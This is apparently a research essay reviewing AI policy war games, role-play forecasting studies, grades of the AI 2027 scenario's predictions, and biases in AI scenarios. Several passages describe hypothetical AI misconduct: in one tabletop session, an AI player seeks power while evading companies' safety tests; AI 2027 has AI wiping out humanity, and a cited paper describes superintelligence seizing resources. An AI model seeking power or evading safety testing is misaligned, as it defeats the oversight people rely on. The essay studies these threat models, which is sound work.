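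RAND also tries to learn what information, capabilities and plans players wish they had, so its sessions probably produce a list of things to acquire. Such a list doesn't show what a government should buy first or what it should give up to pay for it. RAND could ask players to divide a fixed budget among their requests, as the freight experts divided points among investments.

The advice also depended on what players already believed. In Two Moonshots, players who worried less about threats to humanity than about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. A group made up entirely of either kind would produce a fairly united report, so organisers can influence the result through their choice of players, even unintentionally.

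Disagreements among players may be more useful than the advice they give. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Analysts can study whether such an advantage is likely, and how long it would last, before anyone has to decide whether to take such action.

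### Intelligence Rising

In RAND's sessions everyone is on the same side, and the scenario writers decide what the opponents do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) studies a game called Intelligence Rising, in which teams compete. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

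Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, such as nationalising a company or blockading Taiwan. It also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. Teams choose without knowing their rivals' choices and can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice, each team's budget, and its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.

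"Radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. A team that deploys it usually has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe, and if it is not, the story ends badly for everyone.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The three facilitators separately listed what they remembered, then grouped their observations into 12 recurring patterns. Teams often stole one another's AI secrets. Companies told governments that safety was vital but neglected it themselves. When one side was about to win, the other sometimes attacked to stop it. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and somebody usually broke them. The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between governments, or a pause before the most advanced AI arrived.

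Several of the patterns follow closely from the rules.

| Pattern in the games | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments respond slowly to AI | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early |
| Teams spy on one another | Every team has a cyber-power score and can act in secret |
| Elections disrupt American policy | The United States holds an election every two turns, partly decided by dice |
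| Teams compete for researchers, data and computing power | These resources determine how much research a team can do |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say openly that they designed the game so that companies would outpace passive governments, because they thought the world worked this way. They may well be right, but governments falling behind in most games isn't new evidence that real ones will.

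Another result depends less on the rules. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many of the players knew about the risks and some worked on them. This is a worrying sign of how competition affects people. However, the players were trying to win a game that was nearly over, and nobody would really be hurt if the dice went against them, whereas a real chief executive would have much more to lose.

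The study has other limits, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote about it, and they exchanged lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent. They filled in a record after only 17 of the 43 games. The players tended to be young, well educated, affluent and from Europe or North America. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI.

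The choice of players especially affects what the study reports about China. Players portraying the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those portraying the American government, and the facilitators became more accepting of China winning the race, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. But most players were Westerners, who were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Their behaviour is evidence of what they imagine Chinese leaders would do, which is a weak reason to change one's mind about China.

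In 2019, the designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to persuade players that rapid progress was possible. By 2024, they thought the game's pace had been closer to actual progress than their own estimates.

### Changing who wants a pause

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which one person plays the AI and others play governments, AI companies and people working on safety. The person playing the AI draws its goals at random from a range that includes dangerous goals, harmless ones and mixtures of the two. In the Arctic war game that Wolfe describes, by contrast, an AI played Russia.

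One participant's account of two sessions shows how much the result depends on the starting assumptions. In the first session, the American government was far more competent, and more worried about AI, than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, China could not persuade even Brazil to support a counterproposal, and the humans won easily. In the second, the competent and worried government was China's, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, and nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and unwilling to compromise. The game began only about nine months before AI far surpassed human abilities, which left little time to negotiate.

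Changing which government wanted a pause therefore seems to have reversed the outcome. But only one group played each version, and someone else involved thought China could have bargained more aggressively. Another group might have done so. Even if every group got the same two results, those results would show only what follows if Washington or Beijing behaves in a certain way, not how likely either government is to behave that way.

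Other assumptions matter too. The AIs gained power largely by advising people in conflict with one another, and the participant was unsure whether real AIs would be so persuasive. One critic expected the future to contain thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, rather than a handful. An attendee replied that the game did include a great many AIs, but the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the computing power.

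In the second session, the AI sought power but would not break certain ethical rules to get it. The American companies' safety tests checked mainly for flagrant misconduct, so they missed the power-seeking. Researchers could check this result by training a small model to seek power within similar limits and seeing whether existing tests detect it.

### How much a few sessions can prove

If players would ask for a particular capability in two-thirds of all the sessions RAND could hold, the chance that it comes up in all four sessions of Robot Insurgency is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. So a request that all four groups made might still be one that many other groups would not make. Forty-three sessions with typical players would almost eliminate this problem, but they would not correct a biased script, because every group would receive the same one.

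The bias may be deliberate, and for a good reason. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. The organisers chose scenarios that would draw attention to "largely neglected risks", including a war between superintelligent systems and the loss of control over one. The main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of possible futures, including AI that matches or surpasses humans within five years. That may be good advice, but participants who had spent a day on such futures were unlikely to conclude that governments could ignore them.

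A control group would help separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of its script. Researchers could give the Robot Insurgency briefing to similar officials, ask each to write down what the government would need, and compare their lists with those from the sessions. Research on brainstorming suggests that officials writing alone might well think of more needs than those working in a group. If so, the exercise would have to be useful for some other reason, perhaps because it shows officials how their colleagues would object.

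Researchers could also vary the script. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future players a way to identify the attacker quickly, to see whether it helps. If they randomly assigned groups to the old and new versions, they could test whether the new capability led to faster or different decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for governments and funders to support more experimental war games of this sort, to provide evidence about how people make decisions with AI.

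### When role-play predicts what people do

There is evidence that role-play can predict decisions, though RAND does not claim to predict anything. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested it on six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike over pay and a disagreement between American football players and team owners over sharing revenue. Some people read a description and predicted the outcome. Others role-played the people involved, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, also made predictions.

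Green repeated the comparison using eight conflicts in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004). Green and Armstrong asked in *Role thinking* (2011) whether people could do as well by only imagining themselves in each party's position.

| Test | Method | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Six conflicts (2002) | Unaided judgement | 28% |
| | Game theory experts | 37% |
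| | Role-play | 64% |
| Eight conflicts (2004) | Unaided judgement | 32% |
| | Game theory experts | 31% |
| | Role-play | 62% |
| Nine conflicts (2011) | Guessing | 28% |
| | Students imagining each role | 33% |
| | Naval postgraduates imagining each role | 31% |
| | Role-play | 60% |

Thinking hard about another party's position barely improved on guessing, but acting out the conflict roughly doubled the success rate. Perhaps people can't work out in their heads how each side will react to the other's reactions, and find out only when someone responds.

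The three tests are less independent than they look. Four of the six original conflicts came from earlier research, mostly Armstrong's, as did five of the eight in the second test. If role-play suited those disputes, reusing them would repeat the success. Green also wrote some of the descriptions already knowing how the disputes had ended, and may have unintentionally included clues. But people who read the descriptions and used their own judgement did no better than chance, so any clues would have had to help only the role-players.

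Role-play also used more people per forecast. In the 2002 study, 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, about six people each, while 290 people using their own judgement produced 207. Later research found no sign that collaboration alone improves such forecasts, so group size probably doesn't explain the gap.

Armstrong's published commentary, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), argues that the design of the 2002 study favoured the game theorists. It finds that in the conflicts where role-players with opposing interests interacted, game theory was right 28% of the time, no better than chance, and role-play was right 61% of the time. This criticism favours role-play, but Armstrong is a long-standing advocate of the method.

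These results offer little support for treating RAND's sessions as forecasts. Nobody in Robot Insurgency plays China, so the players have to imagine how China would react, as the naval postgraduates did with little success. Intelligence Rising is closer to Green's method because participants play the rivals. But an earlier review by Armstrong, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, concludes that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict are responding to a large change. Intelligence Rising has at least four parties, covers several years and includes technologies that nobody has used, whereas Green's disputes were about things the role-players understood, such as pay.

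The method could be more useful for a narrower question about AI. Suppose a government wants an AI company to postpone releasing a model, and the company refuses. Researchers could give 20 pairs of small teams the same description of the dispute, have each pair negotiate, and record how many talks ended in a delay, a compromise or a lawsuit. They would publish the results before the real dispute ended. Even if such forecasts were right 60% of the time, the government would still need a plan for the other outcomes.

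### Whether anyone acts on the results

A role-play can predict behaviour correctly and still fail to change a decision. In 1999 New Zealand's government split its remaining electricity generator into three companies, and a competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The simulated behaviour differed so much from what the executives expected that they ignored it. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

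This is one manager's recollection, and people remember ignored warnings best when they come true. Still, it suggests that an organisation may need to decide before an exercise what result would make it change its plans. Otherwise, executives can easily dismiss surprising results, which are what they most need from the exercise.

Smith and colleagues do not report any plan or budget that changed because of Robot Insurgency. They plan to run more exercises, with improved options for players. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe that the game can greatly change players' beliefs about AI, but they base this on conversations during and just after play. When they published their study, a separate project was testing this with surveys and interviews. Even if players' beliefs did change, that would not show that they acted differently at work.

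A policy adopted after an exercise is not necessarily an effect of it. Kraprayoon and Ee report in *When AI runs the operations* that the US promised, in its March 2026 cyber strategy, to quickly adopt AI agents to defend networks and disrupt opponents. Some players in every session of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted AI-based cyberdefences. But AI companies, security firms and many officials had their own reasons to want them, and the strategy might well have been identical if RAND had never held a session. To show influence, researchers would need more specific evidence, such as a budget document that cites the exercise or an official who can explain what they had planned to do before it.

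Real attacks can also be used to check what players asked for. Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 and early 2026. In November 2025, according to Kraprayoon and Ee, the AI company Anthropic attributed a real operation involving AI agents to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The assessment came from a company rather than a government, which supports the players' view that officials would need AI developers' help to identify an attacker. But developers may be less able to help in cases like the second turn of the European exercise, where criminals can run a powerful model on their own computers and its developer cannot see what they do.

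The exercises differ in how closely their crises resemble past events. FlowGPT's premise, that criminals could use a widely available model for serious attacks, fits the title finding of Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. The scale of the crisis in Robot Insurgency has less precedent. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected, though AI may change some of the reasons for this.

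A proper comparison would check the players' requests against records of several real incidents. Investigators could find out how long it took to identify the attacker, who did so, which systems needed to be shut down, and whether a missing plan or capability made the damage worse. They would also look for problems that no group of players had mentioned. RAND's notes already contain half of the material, because they record what each group thought it would need.

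## How have published AI scenarios held up against events?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative scenario published on 3 April 2025, aims for "predictive accuracy", whereas RAND uses its invented crises for practice. The scenario gives dates and numbers for much of its story, and people have been comparing it with events ever since.

### The story and its date

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to AGI. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but few people use them, while coding agents begin to work more like employees. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has a model especially good at helping with AI research. China centralises its AI projects in mid-2026. OpenBrain's systems surpass its best human programmers in March 2027, and AI advances to superintelligence over the rest of that year. In one of the story's two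 endings, the race continues and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, a slowdown lets people keep control of AI, though only a few hold real power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the result to make it more engaging.

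Writing forwards like this can make a story too fast, even if every step is the most likely one. Suppose three advances must follow one another, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. A writer who picks the more likely duration each time will have all three advances happen within nine months, which has a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of occurring. It is twice as likely that exactly one advance takes nine months, for a total of 15.

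In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, were somewhat later, so they gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. For example, someone might give AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and spread the other 44% over later years. The mode is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

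In *Introducing AI 2027*, published at the launch, Alexander writes that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", when AI starts to improve itself very rapidly, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. They kept 2027 in the story because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Readers can therefore test both the story, which will look right if AGI arrives in 2027, and the median forecasts, which will look right if it arrives in 2029.

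### Grading a story by its speed

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains how the team checks its own work. They write a detailed scenario, wait, and see whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust the remaining dates. For example, if a development that took six months in the scenario took eight in reality, events would be moving at 75% of the scenario's pace.

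| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was much slower than predicted. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, and it rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of the expected 13. But in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, an early check by the blogger wingspan, one reader argued for counting a score of 80.2% that Anthropic had reported using extra computing power on each problem, which would make the gain about 8 points.

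Revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted, and the gap later widened. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The way such different results are averaged makes a large difference to the overall figure. The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. Grouping the predictions into categories and then combining the categories gave a pace between 58% and 66%, which the team summarised as about 65%. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because it didn't want computing power to dominate the result, and it considers direct measures of AI's abilities more informative.

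That is a sensible reason, but the choice changes the forecast. In the story, the advance from full coding automation to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and takes up 2027. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027. At 84%, the start would be May 2027, and at 58%, April 2028. The team could therefore have moved its forecast by almost a year through this choice alone. It also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after that adjustment its forecast for the whole advance was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

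Individual grades can be just as sensitive to which version of a forecast is used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of programming task that models can complete 80% of the time. That length was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

Overestimating the starting point can also make later growth look too small. The team later decided that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the story, so AI's contribution seemed hardly to have grown, although the team believed that it had.

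The team found that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. It admits that some were easy. For example, the story describes companies training models to follow written rules, which they were already doing when it came out. A harder prediction was that no incident in 2025 would be as extreme as those of 2023–24, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The team lists as a possible counterexample the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, but users had partly prompted Grok, and a footnote in the story had excluded behaviour that users encouraged.

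### From 65% to five months ahead

The assessment changed several times in 2026. The table also shows Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Month in 2026 | Events compared with the story | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% of the pace | 2029 |
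| April | No new grade | Mid-2028 |
| August | 70–90% of the pace | November 2027 |
| November | AI-driven acceleration five months ahead | No new date, but a stronger milestone likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give two main reasons for the change in April. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of task that models could complete was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the length of task an automated coder would need to manage from three years to one. The second reason relies more on his own impression than the first, which comes from measurements.

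In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. However, they had also changed the set of predictions they graded by dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one about SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. Old predictions do become less useful for judging current progress, but the change means that the February and August grades are not directly comparable, and it may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

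The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen on the survey measure the team had chosen. The team wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that the team's impression came from talking to people unusually interested in AI. A team member agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the measure over the team's impressions. The same discussion raised a better reason to leave public attention out of the pace estimate, since public awareness doesn't make AI advance faster.

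The November verdict relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story reaches five months later.

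Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the team's forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions. The whole team now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

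The earlier grades, including the 65%, combined many measures, while "five months ahead" concerns AI's contribution to progress at a single company, so it isn't an improved score on the same test. In August, AI's effect on research had been one of the measures furthest behind the story. Either it grew extraordinarily quickly in a few months, or estimates of it are so uncertain that they can put the same period well behind or well ahead of the story, or both. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

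Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think they overstated AI's contribution. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR had not ruled this out as an important cause of faster progress. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling experimental computing power relative to its usual trend would speed up progress by 24%, even if AI helped no more than before.

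Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, even a sevenfold increase would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to avoid going back from the best models to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This result is a good reason to doubt the polls, though it probably understates AI's total effect, since researchers who went back to GPT-5.2 would still have a capable model.

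Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between these two in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely, "but not so far under", and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

### Checks by other people

Early outside checks were broadly favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, judged events to be about a month behind the scenario, but noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

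By spring 2026 an independent tracker was following 53 predictions from the story. It rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. So 51% of the predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Excluding the last two groups, which had no clear verdict, raises that share to 87%.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found an "unnerving" number of parallels between the scenario and events. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had been the most cautious contributor to the original forecasts of when AI would surpass human programmers. It moved its own median forecast by only one year, from 2032 to 2031. It acknowledged that a story is hard to score, because there is no obvious way to count how many details were right or how close they came.

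One of its parallels shows the difficulty. In the story, the government's growing involvement gets "AI safety sympathizers" at the leading company sidelined or fired. In February 2026 the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to cross certain lines, though a judge later blocked the designation. In both cases a concern for safety got people into political trouble. But the story describes individual employees, while the real event was a dispute between a company and the government, and few readers in 2025 would have taken the first as a prediction of the second.

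The story was more specific about hacking. In it, a model becomes a good hacker because it was trained to code and use the web. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had developed powerful hacking abilities as a by-product of general improvements. FutureSearch compares this with a passage set in late 2025, which would make events a few months late. The tracker compares it with a more advanced model that appears in the story in early 2027, which makes events about a year early. The two graders disagreed about the timing because they matched the same evidence to different parts of the story.

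A survey avoids this problem by collecting numerical forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed forecasts by 421 people about the end of 2025. Most participants had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
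| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Like Kokotajlo's team, these forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench and too little revenue, and they also overestimated public concern. The similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis and the survey was designed around much the same view of AI.

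Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. On the Brier scale from the geopolitical tournament, these estimates average about 0.52, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A story without probabilities can't be scored this way, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

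Todd compared several groups of forecasters and found that most had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although he relies on the team's own August grade for its overall pace. Comparing forecasters is more useful than grading *AI 2027* alone, because it shows that the events weren't obvious to everyone. But progress in mathematics, programming and revenue may all have had the same causes, so a forecaster who was simply optimistic about AI could have done well on all three.

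### Older predictions

Part of the interest in *AI 2027* comes from Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the story with predicting models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and broad controls on exports of AI chips.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, published on 1 December, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly came true, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Kokotajlo had expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI systems that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological networks. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, whose technical predictions are roughly on track, although China has not centralised its AI companies as the scenario predicted. The export controls are an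 exception, since they were a political prediction that came true. The pattern is still plausible, because trends in computing power are easier to extrapolate than government decisions.

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". One scorecard assessed eight of its predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track, including rapid growth in investment, and one was wrong. Two were still open, and two were too early to grade.

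The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind the best private ones. Freely available Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. When a reader objected that investors clearly still valued private models, the grader replied that a private model could be valuable even if its lead didn't last long. The scorecard also lists what would change this verdict, such as the gap growing to more than 18 months for two generations of models. A rule like this makes it harder for a grader to change the standard later, and few other grades of AI scenarios include one.

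### What a good grade can show

Many of these grades come from people with a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project graded its own story, and the people behind the tracker and the *Situational Awareness* scorecard want readers for their projects. The AI Futures Project has been open about its errors, and its 65% was lower than several figures it could have defended. But that figure still depends on the team's choices about which predictions to include and how to average them. If writers published a list of claims and a method of averaging with their story, an outside grader could use them.

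Fame is another source of bias. Suppose 100 people wrote stories about AI in 2021, and each had a 3% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck. There is about a 95% chance that at least one would succeed, and people would still be discussing that story. *AI 2027* is better evidence of skill in this respect, because it became famous before anyone could check most of it.

Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 also provide little support for what the story says about late 2027. The early part mostly extends existing trends, whereas the later part depends on AI speeding up AI research. Someone who expects AI to keep improving at a steady rate could agree with nearly all of the early predictions and reject the ending. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later, so a year of results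 could not show which group was right. METR's findings are more relevant because they concern this acceleration. But, as Tadepalli argues, AI that speeds up AI research may still struggle in fields where data is harder to collect.

A single story also can't show whether its writers are well calibrated. Its many details make the exact sequence very unlikely, so a grader can count how many came true but doesn't know how many should have. The team's separate forecasts are easier to test because they include probabilities. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Eli Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. If METR's November estimate is right, an event has already happened that had a probability below 4% under the team's most aggressive model. That could be bad luck, since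 such events should happen occasionally, but it casts more doubt on the model than any missed detail could cast on the story.

A scenario with specific dates is most useful for exposing particular assumptions. In its August update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the chapter about China "waking up" in mid-2026 was wrong, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or given heavy priority to acquiring computing power. A vaguer warning that China might one day take AI more seriously might never have been proved wrong. Anyone who had used the scenario to plan for a single Chinese national project could now see that this part of the plan needed revisiting, even if the rest of the scenario was only a few months late.

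## Which risks do these exercises miss, and how do they sway their audience?

Anyone grading *AI 2027* can check only the events it includes. If it omits a risk, the grade won't reflect the omission, and readers have no particular reason to think of that risk. Workshops, games and films have the same limitation, because someone chooses the subject, the period and the participants in advance.

Fröhling and colleagues are unusually open about this step. Before using a language model to generate risks, they listed 13 AI products and kept four. They dropped AI-powered exoskeletons for workers because they doubted the effects would be wide enough, and digital copies of human minds in video games because there was too little public debate about them. All four remaining products offer some form of personal support. These criteria suit a study of products at different stages of development, but a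 government that used them to look for neglected risks would exclude the ones nobody was discussing.

### Fiction as evidence

Film-makers and novelists choose plots mainly to entertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, reports in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when the subject of advanced AI came up, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

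Some people discussing AI risk treated films as something like historical cases rather than prophecies. They asked whether building a very smart machine had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might ask what led to the fall of an Italian city-state. But a screenwriter invented that war because it suited the film, so it is no evidence of how often such machines would start one.

A novelist has to pick one outcome rather than spread probability over many, as a forecaster can. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

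People who start from a story also skip most of the work of forecasting. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures and a film shows one of them. Evidence that multiplies its odds by 256 raises its probability from about 0.1% to only 20%. Multiplying the odds by another 16 raises it to 80%. Most of the evidence is needed to make that future a serious candidate, and people who begin by asking whether the world will resemble *The Matrix* never ask whether they have that evidence. They also tend to ask who would win a war against machines, rather than how a machine's goals would depend on the way people built it.

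Yudkowsky relies mainly on his own conversations, including one in which he caught himself defending a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as if the character's missing hardware were a real misfortune. He did not measure how common this mistake is, but the reasoning is wrong however often people use it, and the same is true when the scenario is a serious one. Someone who cites *AI 2027* as a case of an arms race ending in disaster makes the same mistake, although its writers tried much harder than a screenwriter to choose likely events.

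### Short horizons and preferred futures

Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Talk Futures*, examined how researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, write about the future. They searched 11 leading outlets for papers from 2008 to 2023 containing words such as "futures" or "tomorrow", and kept the 2,621 most cited. Only 205 (8%) discussed the future in any depth. Another 259 mentioned it in passing, usually in a sentence or two about the possible benefits of a new technology.

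Even in the 205 papers, researchers seldom looked far ahead. Sanchez and colleagues write that researchers neglect futures 50 or 100 years away, and that papers seldom give any concrete period, even five years or a decade. They cite just six papers with detailed long-term considerations. Many of the other researchers may have had no particular horizon in mind, which would make their visions hard to check at any date. Fröhling and colleagues summarise the finding slightly differently, as a scarcity of horizons of 10 to 50 years.

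Sanchez and colleagues attribute the narrowness partly to researchers' habit of starting from an existing technology and extending it in a straight line. Pressure to publish quickly and funding for feasible products also discourage researchers from looking further ahead. Their sample may exaggerate the problem, because it includes only highly cited papers, and strange work about distant futures may attract fewer citations.

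Exercises with short time horizons can miss harms that take years to appear. One of the reviewed papers points out that successful technologies stay in use for years, and that people are more likely to notice their wider effects after five years than after five months. A workshop on the first year of an AI companion might cover privacy and bad advice but miss what happens to adults who have had one since childhood.

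Organisers may also prefer pleasant futures. GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, says foresight work tends to identify positive or preferred futures, and it wants more study of "un-futures", meaning uncertain, unlikely and undesirable ones. It gives no figures for this tendency, but the passing mentions that Sanchez and colleagues found do lean towards benefits. Exercises about AI risk lean the other way. RAND invents crises, and the Centre for Future Generations deliberately left out some futures without large-scale misuse. The direction probably depends on the organiser's job, such as designing a product or planning for emergencies.

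AI stories can leave out ordinary outcomes. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who complained that these stories offer either a miracle cure or a catastrophe. The scholars said stories about cooking, cleaning, gardening and other daily uses were missing. Chubb and colleagues argue that such stories lose out because they attract less attention and advertising. The interviewers asked directly which stories were dominant and which were missing, so the study records informed opinions and does not count the stories in circulation. The explanation for this gap is plausible, however, and would apply to everyday harms as much as to everyday benefits.

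### Sudden and gradual disasters

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, enormous event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

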